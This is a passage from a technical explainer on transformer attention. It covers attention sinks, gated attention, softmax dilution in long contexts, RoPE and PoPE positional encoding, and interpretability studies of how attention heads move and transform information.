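Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that some tasks can't be done without a sink. In the task studied, the model must return the average of the earlier tokens' vectors at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer model gave ordinary tokens a noticeable share of the weight at a non-trigger position, $W_V$ would have to shrink their vectors to almost nothing to keep the output at zero whatever those tokens contain. But then the model couldn't return their average at the trigger. So as the error approaches zero, nearly all the weight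 at every non-trigger position must go to the start token. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position.

Ran-Milo also shows that the same task needs no sink if we replace softmax with ReLU, a function that sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The resulting weights don't have to sum to one, so they can all be zero.

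The two accounts are compatible, since Barbero and colleagues explain why inactive heads might benefit a network and Ran-Milo explains why a softmax head needs a sink to be inactive. But some sinks do contribute to the head's output. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues, reports evidence from Llama-2-7B that a head receives nearly the same vector from its sink tokens at every destination. Such a sink adds a nearly constant vector to the residual stream, and it would be misleading to call this vector a message from the first token.

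### Gates and sink terms

Designers can also give a head an explicit way to return little. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply the head's result by a gate:

$$r_i' = r_i \odot \sigma(W_G x_i)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The matrix $W_G$ is learned, and the gate depends only on the destination's vector. If the gate's entries are close to zero, the head returns almost nothing, whatever the attention weights are.

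Qiu and colleagues compared several designs in models with 15 billion parameters.

| Design | Average weight on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Gate on the head's result | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| Gate on the values | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Gate on the result, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The sink stayed with the limited gate, which can't close, and this is good evidence that sinks largely serve to switch heads off. The gate on the values was less effective at removing the sink, probably because that gate depends on the source token. It can weaken a value for every destination, but it can't turn the head off for one destination and leave it on for another.

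Gating the result number by number also changes a source's contribution to $A_{ij} W_O\, \text{diag}(g_i)\, W_V x_j$, where $g_i$ is the gate and $\text{diag}(g_i)$ is a matrix with the gate's numbers on its diagonal. $W_O$ and $W_V$ no longer merge into one matrix for every destination. A gated head could therefore avoid the "keep in bay" errors described earlier, because the gates for "in" and "at" could let through different parts of the value of "keep".

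A simpler design adds a learned number $b$ to the denominator of softmax:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_m \exp(s_{im})}$$

The weights now sum to less than one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes such a term in every head of these open models and says it lets a head "pay no attention to any tokens". *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that the term is a kind of gate. If $D$ is the sum of the exponentials for the real tokens, the head returns its ordinary result multiplied by $D / (D + e^b)$.

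This factor grows with the total of all the matches, so many poor matches can raise it as much as one good match. If $b$ is 5, three tokens that score 0 give a factor of 0.02, but a thousand such tokens give 0.87, and the head returns 0.87 times the average of their values.

A sink term doesn't always eliminate ordinary sinks. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2025) still found first-token sinks in gpt-oss-20b, especially in the middle layers. The paper suggests that the model uses the first token to add a constant vector, which the sink term can't supply because it has no value vector.

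Several open-weight models now use gated attention. *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) lists it in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says that Trinity Large uses it to improve comprehension of context. According to *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, Kimi K3.1 Pro combines 24 layers of gated sparse attention with 69 layers of another type. The *LLM Architecture Gallery*, an online catalogue, lists gated attention in Inkling 2 Mini, released in November 2026.

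### Dilution in long texts

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that softmax attention must spread out as the number of sources grows. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the highest and lowest scores. With $n$ sources, every weight then lies between two limits:

$$\frac{1}{n} e^{-\delta} \le A_{ij} \le \frac{1}{n} e^{\delta}$$

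If $\delta$ has a fixed maximum, every weight shrinks towards zero as $n$ increases. They show that $\delta$ has such a maximum in a transformer with a finite vocabulary, because its layers are continuous and keep their outputs within a bounded region.

The result concerns the limit, and $e^{\delta}$ can be very large. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the spread of scores in Gemma 2B averaged 5.69 across heads and reached 14.78. A head with the average spread could give any one token at most about 7 per cent of the weight among 4,000 sources. With the largest spread, the maximum would be above 99 per cent.

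Veličković and colleagues trained a small model with one attention head, using sets of at most 16 items, to find the largest item in a set and report one of its features. Its accuracy fell from 98.6 per cent on sets of 16 items to 53.8 per cent on sets of 1,024 and 12.4 per cent on sets of 16,384.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, tested how well a model retrieves documents when dilution sets in. They trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of documents and output the code number of the one that answers a question. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. On a set of web search questions, the model found the right document 95.8 per cent of the time with 500 documents and 0.2 per cent of the time with 10,000.

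They then split the output of a middle layer into the part that came from the right document and the part that came from everything else. As the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents, the right document's part fell from 0.91 of the output's length to 0.01, while the whole output shrank by only 36 per cent. The layer still added a vector of similar size to the residual stream, but that vector was now an average of irrelevant documents. This differs from what we would expect of a failed request, which is to return nothing, or at least something recognisable as a failure.

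Besides dilution, the matches also got worse with more documents. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer gave the right document the highest score for 33 per cent of the questions, compared with 8 per cent with 10,000 documents.

### Keeping attention sharp

*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) describes two main remedies, which are to sharpen the weights or to limit which tokens can receive any. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, sharpens them by multiplying every score by $c \ln n$, where $c$ is a learned number. If the right token's original score is $\Delta$ higher than that of each competitor, its weight becomes roughly

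$$\frac{1}{1 + n^{1 - c\Delta}}$$

This stays high as $n$ grows, as long as $c\Delta > 1$. *TabICLv2* (2026) cites a separate theoretical result that scaling with the logarithm of the length is necessary to keep attention sharp.

Other designs restrict which tokens a head can draw on. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compresses groups of tokens into single entries, then selects a fixed number of entries for each query and attends only to those. Each entry serves as both key and value, so in this model a single vector is both advertisement and payload. *DashAttention* (2026) notes that attention over the best $k$ tokens can't spread across more than $k$ of them. However, if the selected tokens share an ordinary softmax, their weights still sum to one, so selection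 alone doesn't let a head return nothing.

Gollapudi and colleagues tried three of these remedies on the collection of 10,000 documents. A sink term raised accuracy only from 0.2 to 2.5 per cent. Scaling the scores with the logarithm of the number of documents raised it to at least 16 per cent, and passing only the 256 most promising documents to the later layers raised it to 18.8 per cent. A conventional search system built on the same language model reached 20.2 per cent. The last two remedies closed most of the gap with the conventional system, but all the systems did far worse than on the small collection.

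### Attention as smoothing and as memory

Two older ideas from statistics and neural networks describe this behavior better than a request does. Kernel smoothing estimates an unknown quantity at some point by averaging known values, with more weight on those observed nearby. The function that turns closeness into weight is called a kernel. In a head, the query is the point, the keys are the places where observations were made, and the values are what was observed there. We can rewrite the exponential of the score as

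$$e^{q \cdot k} = e^{|q|^2/2} \; e^{|k|^2/2} \; e^{-|q-k|^2/2}$$

where $|q|$ is the length of $q$. The first factor is the same for every source and cancels in softmax. The last is a bell-shaped kernel that falls as the distance between query and key increases, and the middle one favours long keys. If all the keys have the same length, attention is exactly this kind of smoother. (The distances depend on the choice of $M$ in the previous section, although the weights don't.)

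This description explains why a head always returns an average, why many distant points can outweigh one close point, and why a duplicated source counts twice. It also explains the effect of query length, since a longer query makes the average more selective. Doubling the toy query to (4, 0) raises token 1's weight from 0.787 to 0.965, although the query's direction and the keys stay the same. The communicative reading has no obvious counterpart to query length, because "a noun describing a male person" is the same request however long the vector is.

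An associative memory stores pairs of vectors and retrieves the second of a pair when given something similar to the first. In the simplest version, we add up the products of all the pairs in one matrix, then multiply by the query:

$$\Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^T\Big) q = \sum_j (k_j \cdot q)\, v_j$$

This is attention without softmax. For the query (2, 0), it returns (2, 0), with no contribution from tokens 2 and 3, and for a query of zeros it returns zero. So this kind of memory can return nothing, which a softmax head can't do because its weights must sum to 1.

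The memory description instead predicts failures from interference between similar keys. In $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ keys can all be at right angles to one another. With more keys, a query that matches one must partly match others. Suppose the toy head has a fourth token with the key (0.9, 0.44), close to token 1's. The fourth token scores 1.8, and token 1's weight drops to 0.479, even though token 1's key is still the best match. Errors should therefore be blends of items with similar keys. This description would lead us to expect limits like the crowding that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found when GPT-2 copies from long lists.

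### When a lookup is a good description

Softmax can also come very close to choosing one token. If token 1 has a weight of $A_{i1}$, the head's result differs from token 1's value by at most

$$|r_i - v_1| \le (1 - A_{i1}) \, \max_j |v_j - v_1|$$

With a weight of 0.99 on token 1, the error is at most 1 per cent of the largest difference between values, so for most purposes we can say the head looked up token 1. The apostrophe head comes close to this when it is active. Su and colleagues cite a finding that the two largest weights in code-writing models often add up to more than 80 per cent. Qiu and colleagues found that the last layer of their model tended to attend to individual tokens and that gating strengthened this tendency, so removing sinks doesn't necessarily make attention diffuse.

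A large weight on one token doesn't by itself mean the head has retrieved anything useful. The code models concentrated attention on structural tokens such as line breaks. In the larger Llama models, about three quarters of heads gave most of their weight to the first token. When the toy head with a sink has the query (2, 0), the sink gets 94 per cent of the weight, but the head's small output comes entirely from the other tokens. To tell a lookup from an inactive head, we need the size of the value as well as the weight.

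For a lookup to work, the matching token's score must also exceed the others by a larger margin when there are more competitors. Sen Sharma and colleagues typically used prompts with only a handful of items to find filter heads. A head that picks out the one fruit from a short list may return mostly an average when the list has thousands of entries, even if the fruit still has the highest score.

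## How does position enter the match?

The match described so far does not depend on word order. The score $x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$ uses the vectors at two positions, but not the positions themselves. If we shuffle the sources, each token keeps its score, and the head adds up the same weighted values in a different order. A first-layer head would give the same output at "home" in "the dog chased the cat home" and "the cat chased the dog home".

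The causal mask gives deeper layers some information about order, because earlier tokens can attend to fewer tokens. But a single head can't reliably attend to the previous token, as Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues prove in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024). Their counterexample is a start marker followed by the same word twice. The two copies have identical vectors and therefore identical keys, so the last position gives them equal scores, and each gets less than half of the weight.

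Vaswani and colleagues added a vector for each position to the token vectors at the input, which made position part of the content that heads compare. Many newer models instead use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which acts directly on the queries and keys.

### Rotating queries and keys

RoPE divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At position $i$, it turns the point by $i$ times a fixed angle, which differs from plane to plane. If the matrix $R$ turns every plane by one position's worth, the score (leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$) becomes

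$$(R^i q_i)^T (R^j k_j) = q_i^T R^{j-i} k_j$$

Transposing a rotation reverses it, so the query's $i$ turns cancel $i$ of the key's $j$ turns, and only the offset $j - i$ remains. In terms of the residual stream, the score is

$$x_i^T \, W_Q^T R^{j-i} W_K \, x_j$$

*RoPE attention is an exact forward-pass gradient step with softmax intact* (2026) derives the same expression. The head therefore has a different effective QK matrix at each distance. RoPE doesn't rotate the values, so the OV matrix stays the same.

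If the query and the key are both (1, 0) in a single plane, they match perfectly before rotation. After rotation, their score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is the distance between their positions times the speed of rotation.

| Distance in tokens | Score at 1 radian per position | Score at 0.01 radians per position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.99995 |
| 3 | -0.990 | 0.9996 |
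| 6 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 0.862 | 0.540 |
| 314 | 0.987 | -1.000 |

In the fast plane, the matching token scores -0.99 at distance 3. A token with a key of zeros scores 0, so if these were the only two sources, the token that matches nothing would get 73 per cent of the weight. A perfect match of content can therefore lower a token's score, depending on its distance. In the slow plane, this happens only at a distance of hundreds of tokens.

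Real heads add up the scores from many planes. Each head in Gemma 7B has 128 planes, with rotation speeds from 1 radian per token down to about 0.0001 radians per token.

Barbero and colleagues argue that RoPE makes attention fade with distance only in special cases, such as when queries and keys start out aligned. This challenges a common explanation of RoPE. They prove that for any nonzero query and any distance, some key gives the highest score at exactly that distance. For example, if the key in the fast plane is (cos 3, sin 3) instead of (1, 0), the score is -0.99 at distance 0 and 1 at distance 3. For random queries and keys, the average score is zero at every distance.

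### What does a previous-token head request?

The lengths of the query and key in a plane limit how much that plane can add to the score. Barbero and colleagues measured these lengths in Gemma 7B and found that they were much greater, on average, in the slow planes. A few heads relied on the fast planes instead, and these heads attended by position. In the first layer, one such head attends to the destination's own position and another to the previous token. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern.

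The researchers also show how to build a previous-token head. Every token gets the same query $\psi$ and the same key $R\psi$. The key starts one step ahead, so the score is highest when the source is one position behind. In the fast plane, a query of (1, 0) and a key of (cos 1, sin 1) give a score of 1 at distance 1 and 0.54 at distances 0 and 2, but also 0.96 at distance 7, because six more steps nearly complete a full turn. Adding a second plane that rotates half as fast lowers the total at distance 7 to -0.03, while the previous token scores 2. Lengthening the vectors concentrates the attention weights on the previous token as much as we like.

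This head's query is the same for every destination and its keys are all identical, so the selection comes entirely from the rotation. We could say that the head requests "whatever is one place to the left", but its keys advertise nothing. Induction heads, whose match on content fits the communicative reading well, depend on an earlier head of this kind.

Gemma's head only approximates the construction. In one seven-token example, the previous token scored between 13.7 and 35.3, and the destination's own token between -1.5 and 5.2. The previous token's scores were 18 to 45 per cent of what perfectly aligned queries and keys of the same lengths would produce, compared with about 70 per cent or more in the heads that attend to their own position.

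A positional head's request can also vary with the destination's token. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, trained a 12-layer model on sequences in which a number means "go back this many places". In one layer, the angle of the query encoded the number of places, so the query was a real request. The keys still advertised nothing, because they all pointed in roughly the same direction.

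### Heads that match on content

Barbero and colleagues call heads that select by content semantic heads, and suggest that these use the slow planes because distance hardly affects the score there. Many heads combine both kinds of match. The apostrophe head from the previous section, for example, uses fast planes to detect whether the previous token is an apostrophe, and one slow plane to separate the start marker from everything else. For an ordinary destination, the slow plane adds about 25 to the start marker's unscaled score and subtracts about 86 from the score of any other ordinary token. It turns by only 0.0002 radians per token, so if we rotate the published vectors by 8,000 positions, roughly the longest text the model was built for, the contributions are still about 21 and -106.

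But the plane keeps turning, so this match would eventually fail in a longer text. The researchers prove that in a long enough text, a head with one rotating plane can't reliably attend to a given token at every position. They therefore trained versions of Gemma 2B that leave the slowest quarter of the planes unrotated. Perplexity fell slightly on Wikipedia, from 4.463 to 4.441, and barely changed on a second dataset. A model with no rotation scored 4.859. The slowest rotations seem unnecessary, at least for texts of up to 8,000 tokens.

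Matching by content is easier to separate from matching by position in models that leave some coordinates unrotated. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) examined a head that contributes to bracket prediction and has 64 rotated and 192 unrotated coordinates. The head gave its largest weight to the matching opening bracket in 17.6 per cent of cases. The figure was 15.3 per cent with the unrotated coordinates alone and 0.04 per cent with the rotated ones alone. The study also replaced the key at the matching bracket with one from the same position in another text, which had a different type of bracket there. Average attention to that position fell from 0.183 to 0.063. The position had not changed, so the fall must have come from the content of the key. The head is still a poor example of a reliable lookup, because it missed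 the matching bracket most of the time.

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, test whether a head is positional or symbolic by exchanging the tokens at different positions and recomputing the scores. On a given input, the head is positional if the scores stay with the positions and symbolic if they move with the tokens. A head can be both only if it gives every source the same score.

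A graded version of the test was applied to Gemma 2 2B, using a list of 256 people and their favourite colours. Early heads were mostly positional and later ones mostly symbolic. Within each head, slow planes tended to be symbolic and moderately fast ones positional. In some heads, the fastest planes scored high on both measures, meaning they spread attention almost evenly.

Some requests must match on both content and position. In one experimental task, the head has to retrieve the number attached to the most recent occurrence of a symbol, so it must match the symbol and give more weight to later copies. A small model with one rotating plane could not learn this task, but a model with one unrotated plane and one slowly rotating plane could.

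The two kinds of match also differ in how well they work on long texts. In a single plane, all the positions share one circle, so in the 2026 study's construction of a positional head, the best score among $n$ positions exceeds the second best by at most $2\pi^2/n^2$, or about 0.002 for 100 positions. Urrutia and colleagues compared the number task with a similar task in which each step leads to a matching letter. The model trained on letters stayed above 90 per cent accuracy on sequences 53 times longer than those in training, while the model trained on numbers barely generalised to longer ones.

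They found the same difference in GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, all with reasoning turned off. On a one-step version with 100 tokens, every model scored below 10 per cent with numbers and above 65 per cent with letters. This agrees with the theory, but it is evidence only about the models' answers, not their attention heads.

### Separating "what" from "where"

RoPE itself doesn't keep content and position apart. We can describe the query and key in a plane by their lengths, $|q|$ and $|k|$, and their angles before rotation, $\phi_q$ and $\phi_k$. If the plane turns by $\theta$ per position, its contribution to the score is

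$$|q|\,|k| \cos\big((j-i)\,\theta + \phi_k - \phi_q\big)$$

The angles $\phi_q$ and $\phi_k$ depend on content and shift the distance at which the score peaks, so changing what a key represents can change that distance. With the query (1, 0) in the fast plane, a key at angle 0 scores highest at distance 0, and a key at angle 1 scores highest at distance 1.

Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, propose a method called PoPE that removes this interaction. Each number in the query or key gets its own plane and determines only a length, through the function $\mu(z) = \ln(1 + e^z)$, which is always positive. The angle depends only on position:

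$$s_{ij} = \sum_c \mu(q_c)\,\mu(k_c) \cos\big((j-i)\,\theta_c + \delta_c\big)$$

The constant $\delta_c$ is learned but is the same for every token. Content now determines how strongly each plane counts, and the head's preferred distance in that plane is fixed.

The researchers tested this by giving models a string of letters, one letter from the string and a number of places to move left or right from there. The models had to name the letter at the resulting position. Average accuracy was 11 per cent for models with RoPE and 95 per cent for models with PoPE.

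The gains on ordinary text were much smaller. Perplexity fell from 21.55 to 21.33 in a model with 124 million parameters and from 15.85 to 15.45 in one with 774 million. Average accuracy on six language tests rose by less than one percentage point at each size. PoPE helped more with long texts. Its models, trained on 1,024-token sequences, still worked well on texts ten times as long, where RoPE's performance became much worse.

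As a control, the researchers replaced $\mu$ with ReLU, which is also never negative. Content still could not shift the preferred distance, but perplexity in the smallest model was 21.55, the same as with RoPE. So the separation alone doesn't explain the improvement on ordinary text, and the smoother function must matter too.

Other designs separate position from meaning before they reach the attention heads. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) describes models with a separate stream for each, in which heads specialised almost exclusively in one or the other.

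### Less freedom to rewrite the head

Without position, any invertible matrix $M$ could rewrite a head's queries and keys without changing its scores. With RoPE, the rewritten score is

$$(M^T q)^T R^{j-i} (M^{-1} k) = q^T M R^{j-i} M^{-1} k$$

This equals the original score for all queries and keys only if $M R^{j-i} = R^{j-i} M$, that is, if $M$ commutes with the rotations. The matrix used earlier to rewrite the toy head does not commute with them. It turns the query (1, 0) into (1, 1) and leaves the key (1, 0) unchanged, so the score at distance 0 is still 1, but at distance 1 in the fast plane the score changes from 0.54 to -0.30.

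If the planes all turn at different speeds, this leaves only the scalings and rotations within each plane. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) counts 64 free numbers for a head with 64-dimensional queries, two for each plane, down from 4,096. Tran and colleagues point out that attention with RoPE can compute a larger variety of functions because fewer settings of the weights are equivalent.

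No rewriting can move information from a slow plane to a fast one, so we can say which planes a query uses. This gives the query somewhat more meaning of its own than it had without position.

RoPE also changes the effect of a constant in the keys. Some models add a fixed bias $b_K$ to every key. Without rotation, this adds $q_i \cdot b_K$ to every score in a row, which softmax cancels, so Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, could prove that the key bias is redundant. Franco and colleagues write out the score for models such as Pythia, which have both biases and RoPE, and there the term becomes

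$$q_i^T R^{j-i} b_K$$

The key bias's contribution to the score varies with distance. In the fast plane, if the query and the bias are both (1, 0), they add 1 to the score at distance 0, 0.54 at distance 1 and -0.99 at distance 3. The bias can therefore determine where a head attends, even though it is the same for every token and so carries no information about any of them.

### First, second or last mentioned

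RoPE supplies an offset measured in tokens. "The second person mentioned" is a different kind of position, because it stays the same if we insert a long sentence between the first and second names. A model has to work out this order in earlier layers and store it in the residual stream, where heads can match it like any other content. For example, Lee and colleagues found order-of-mention directions in queries and keys. The filter-head experiments also concerned content more than offset, because Sen Sharma and colleagues saved the queries before rotation.

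The lookback experiments on stories about belief suggested that models retrieve facts by order of mention, but each story had only two characters. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists and found that models combine order of mention with two other methods. In one example, the text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. They ran the model on the first text but replaced the final token's residual stream vector with the one from the second. The model's answer depends on what that vector contains.

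| Method | What the patched vector specifies | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair in the list | jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | pie |
| No effect | Nothing that changes the retrieval | tea |

The tests covered nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, the positional method dominated when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers. Many of the other answers were items close to the right place, so the model seemed to represent the order there only roughly.

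Which of the other two methods compensated depended on the answer's position in its group. When the answer came at the end, the model mostly used the lexical method. This is the closest of the three to the communicative reading, since the query specifies "Ann" and the key at the answer marks it as belonging to her. The lexical method can't work for "Who loves tea?", because "Tim" comes before "tea" and the causal mask keeps information about tea out of the vector at "Tim". The model must first identify "Tim" as the answer and then use a pointer to that name to retrieve it.

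The patched vector might have held the answer itself rather than a pointer to it, so the researchers ran another experiment to check. They changed the second text so that its answer was a word missing from the first, such as "cod". If the patched vector already contained the answer, the model should have output "cod", but it didn't. It did output "cod" when they patched the next layer, after retrieval. The vector at the earlier layer therefore held a pointer that had nothing to match in the first text.

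Gur-Arieh and colleagues then fitted a simple formula that adds the three methods, with a broad peak for the positional one and sharp peaks for the others. Its predictions for Gemma 2 2B had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 means identical. A formula that used only the exact place in the list scored 0.44, which was worse than treating all the items as equally likely (0.50).

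Finally, they inserted sentences with no relevant names or objects between the groups. This changed the offsets but not the order of mention. At first, the mixture of methods stayed much the same, even when the text became ten times as long. This is what we would expect if the positional method relies on order and not on token distance. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical method weakened, and information about order almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest this could help explain why language models often miss facts in the middle of long texts.

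## What does the value deliver, and whose information is it?

RoPE rotates queries and keys but usually leaves values alone, so position affects where a head attends without changing what it moves. In the communicative reading, the head moves the source's own information. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), for example, describes the value as supplying the information that a head combines. The formula doesn't require that information to be the source's own. An attended source contributes $W_{OV}\, x_j$, which can differ from the content of token $j$ because $x_j$ may contain information from other tokens and $W_{OV}$ may transform what it extracts.

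### Information from other positions

After the first layer, the residual stream at each position includes whatever earlier heads have added there. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, for example, the vector at "Sally" includes the information that the name belongs to an aunt, which can only come from the previous word. Both the key and the value at "Sally" can include this information.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the mixing in BERT, which reads context on both sides of a word. They calculated how strongly the vector at position $j$ after layer $l$, written $x_j^l$, responds to a small change in each input token's vector $t_i$. They then divided by the total for all tokens:

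$$c_{ij}^l = \frac{|\partial x_j^l / \partial t_i|}{\sum_m |\partial x_j^l / \partial t_m|}$$

| Layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 (last) | 10.7% | 30% |

The texts averaged 58 tokens, so an equal share would be less than 2 per cent. By that standard, the position's own token still stands out in the last layer. Most of the remaining share came from nearby words. These shares measure sensitivity to small changes, which is not quite the same as how much content a vector holds.

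Brunner and colleagues also tried to recover the original token from the mixed vector. They trained a linear map from the last layer back to the input vectors and looked for the closest match within the same text. This identified 93 per cent of tokens. The two results are compatible because a vector with hundreds of dimensions can keep a token's identity in some directions and collect context in others. Each head's value matrix determines which of those directions contribute to what the head delivers from that position.

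Mixing also makes attention weights harder to interpret. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They estimated each word's importance by blanking it out and measuring the effect on the prediction, and compared these estimates with the attention weights of the marker whose vector the model uses for its answer. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second and 0.29 in the last.

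Attention rollout is a proposed correction that traces the attention weights back to the input. It averages each layer's attention pattern with the identity matrix, to account for the part of its own vector that each position keeps, and multiplies the results across layers. Suppose that in the first layer token B attends only to A, while A and C attend only to themselves. In the second layer, C attends only to B. Rollout gives C a half share of its own input, a quarter of B's and a quarter of A's, so half of what C receives from B's position originally came from A.

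With rollout, the correlation in the last layer rose to 0.71. But on a sentiment model, rollout's correlation with another measure of importance was only 0.13, compared with 0.09 for the raw weights. Rollout treats a share of attention as a share of information, ignoring the size of the values and what $W_{OV}$ does to them. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) reviews later measures that account for the size of the transformed values and the effects of layer normalisation.

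Later work on large language models also finds extensive mixing. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the information in residual stream vectors from their entropy, a measure of how much they vary. At a given position, deeper layers carried more information. Within a layer, entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, which happened later in deeper layers. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes a proof that the vector at the last token almost surely determines the entire prompt, and an algorithm that reconstructs the prompt from that vector. A head's value matrix reads only a small number of directions in the vector, so a head that attends to the last token doesn't necessarily deliver the whole prompt.

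Some designers worry that a token's identity gets lost, because a standard model supplies it only at the input. *TIDE* (2026) describes a design that makes the identity available again at every layer, so that a layer does not have to recover it from a vector that also contains context.

Values from different sources also blend at the destination, and the sources can't always be identified from the result. Suppose four tokens have the values (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 give an output of (0.5, 0.5), and so do the weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. Brunner and colleagues prove that different weights can generally give the same output when a text has at least two more tokens than a value has dimensions. For a head with 64-dimensional values, that means at least 66 tokens.

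### Heads that change what they read

The clearest example of a changed payload comes from the French prompt about the opposite of "petit" (small). When Kamath and colleagues traced Claude's answer, "grand" (big), they found links from features for "small" at the source to features for "large" at the destination, and a limited set of heads carried these links. If $d_{small}$ and $d_{large}$ are the two feature directions, each head's contribution to the link is proportional to

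$$A_{ij}\; d_{large}^T\, W_{OV}\, d_{small}$$

The head reads "small" and writes "large", although no word in the prompt means "large". In communicative terms, the message changes on the way.

The destination affects whether this happens, since weakening the query-side features for "opposite" brought the answer back to "petit" and its synonyms. Weakening the key-side features for adjectives had a similar but smaller effect. So the query helps determine whether these heads attend to "petit", while their OV matrices convert small to large. The evidence for the conversion is less direct, because it comes from tracing the links rather than changing the heads' values.

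*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head that attends to a token and makes the model less likely to predict it. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of GPT-2 Small tend to predict a repeat of "love". Head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero) attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

The researchers examined each circuit over the whole vocabulary. For the OV circuit, they assumed that the head attends to one token and that the vector there contains information only about that token. For 84.7 per cent of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. For the QK circuit, they used a query input representing a prediction of one token. In 95.7 per cent of cases, the best-matching key was that same token.

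Since mixing makes the one-token assumption doubtful, they also checked ordinary web text. When the head gave a source token a large weight, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78 per cent of cases. They then removed everything the head did except lowering the logits of attended tokens that the model already predicted strongly. What remained accounted for 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

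This head fits the lookup vocabulary well, since the query finds an earlier copy of a predicted word. It fits the language of requests less well, because the destination already contains the prediction "love", and the head reduces that word's probability when it finds the same word earlier in the text.

### A delivery that redirects another head

A head's output can also matter mainly because it changes where a later head attends. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model has to find the name that occurs only once.

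At the end of the sentence, what they call name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues wanted to know why these heads choose "Mary" over "John". They suspected the queries, because "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much about the task. To find which earlier heads shape the queries, they introduced a method called path patching:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and record every head's output.
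2. Run the original again, but take one earlier head's output from the altered version and freeze all other heads at their original outputs. Record the queries that the name-mover heads would now compute.
3. Run the original a final time with only those queries replaced, and let everything after them change.

The frozen heads block indirect routes, so the result shows what one head contributes directly to the queries. The researchers measured this contribution by the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

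Patching any one of four heads in layers 7 and 8 clearly reduced the logit difference. Patching all four together made the name-mover heads attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers call these S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John". Each is active at the final token and attends mainly to the second "John". The information they deliver from there becomes part of a later head's query, much like the payloads that turn into pointers in stories about belief.

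The output of the S-inhibition heads contains two signals, one for the name "John" and one for the position of its first occurrence. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' whole outputs, not just the path to the queries, with outputs from sentences in which the names or their positions differed.

| Name signal | Logit difference with original position signal | With reversed position signal |
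|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | -0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | -1.96 |
| Reversed (points to "Mary") | 1.77 | -3.16 |

Reversing the position signal has a much larger effect than reversing the name signal. With both reversed, the model scores "John" above "Mary" by about as much as it originally scored "Mary" above "John". The position signal probably represents the distance between the two occurrences of "John", since adding words to the start of the sentence made no difference. The researchers could not say exactly how the model encodes either signal.

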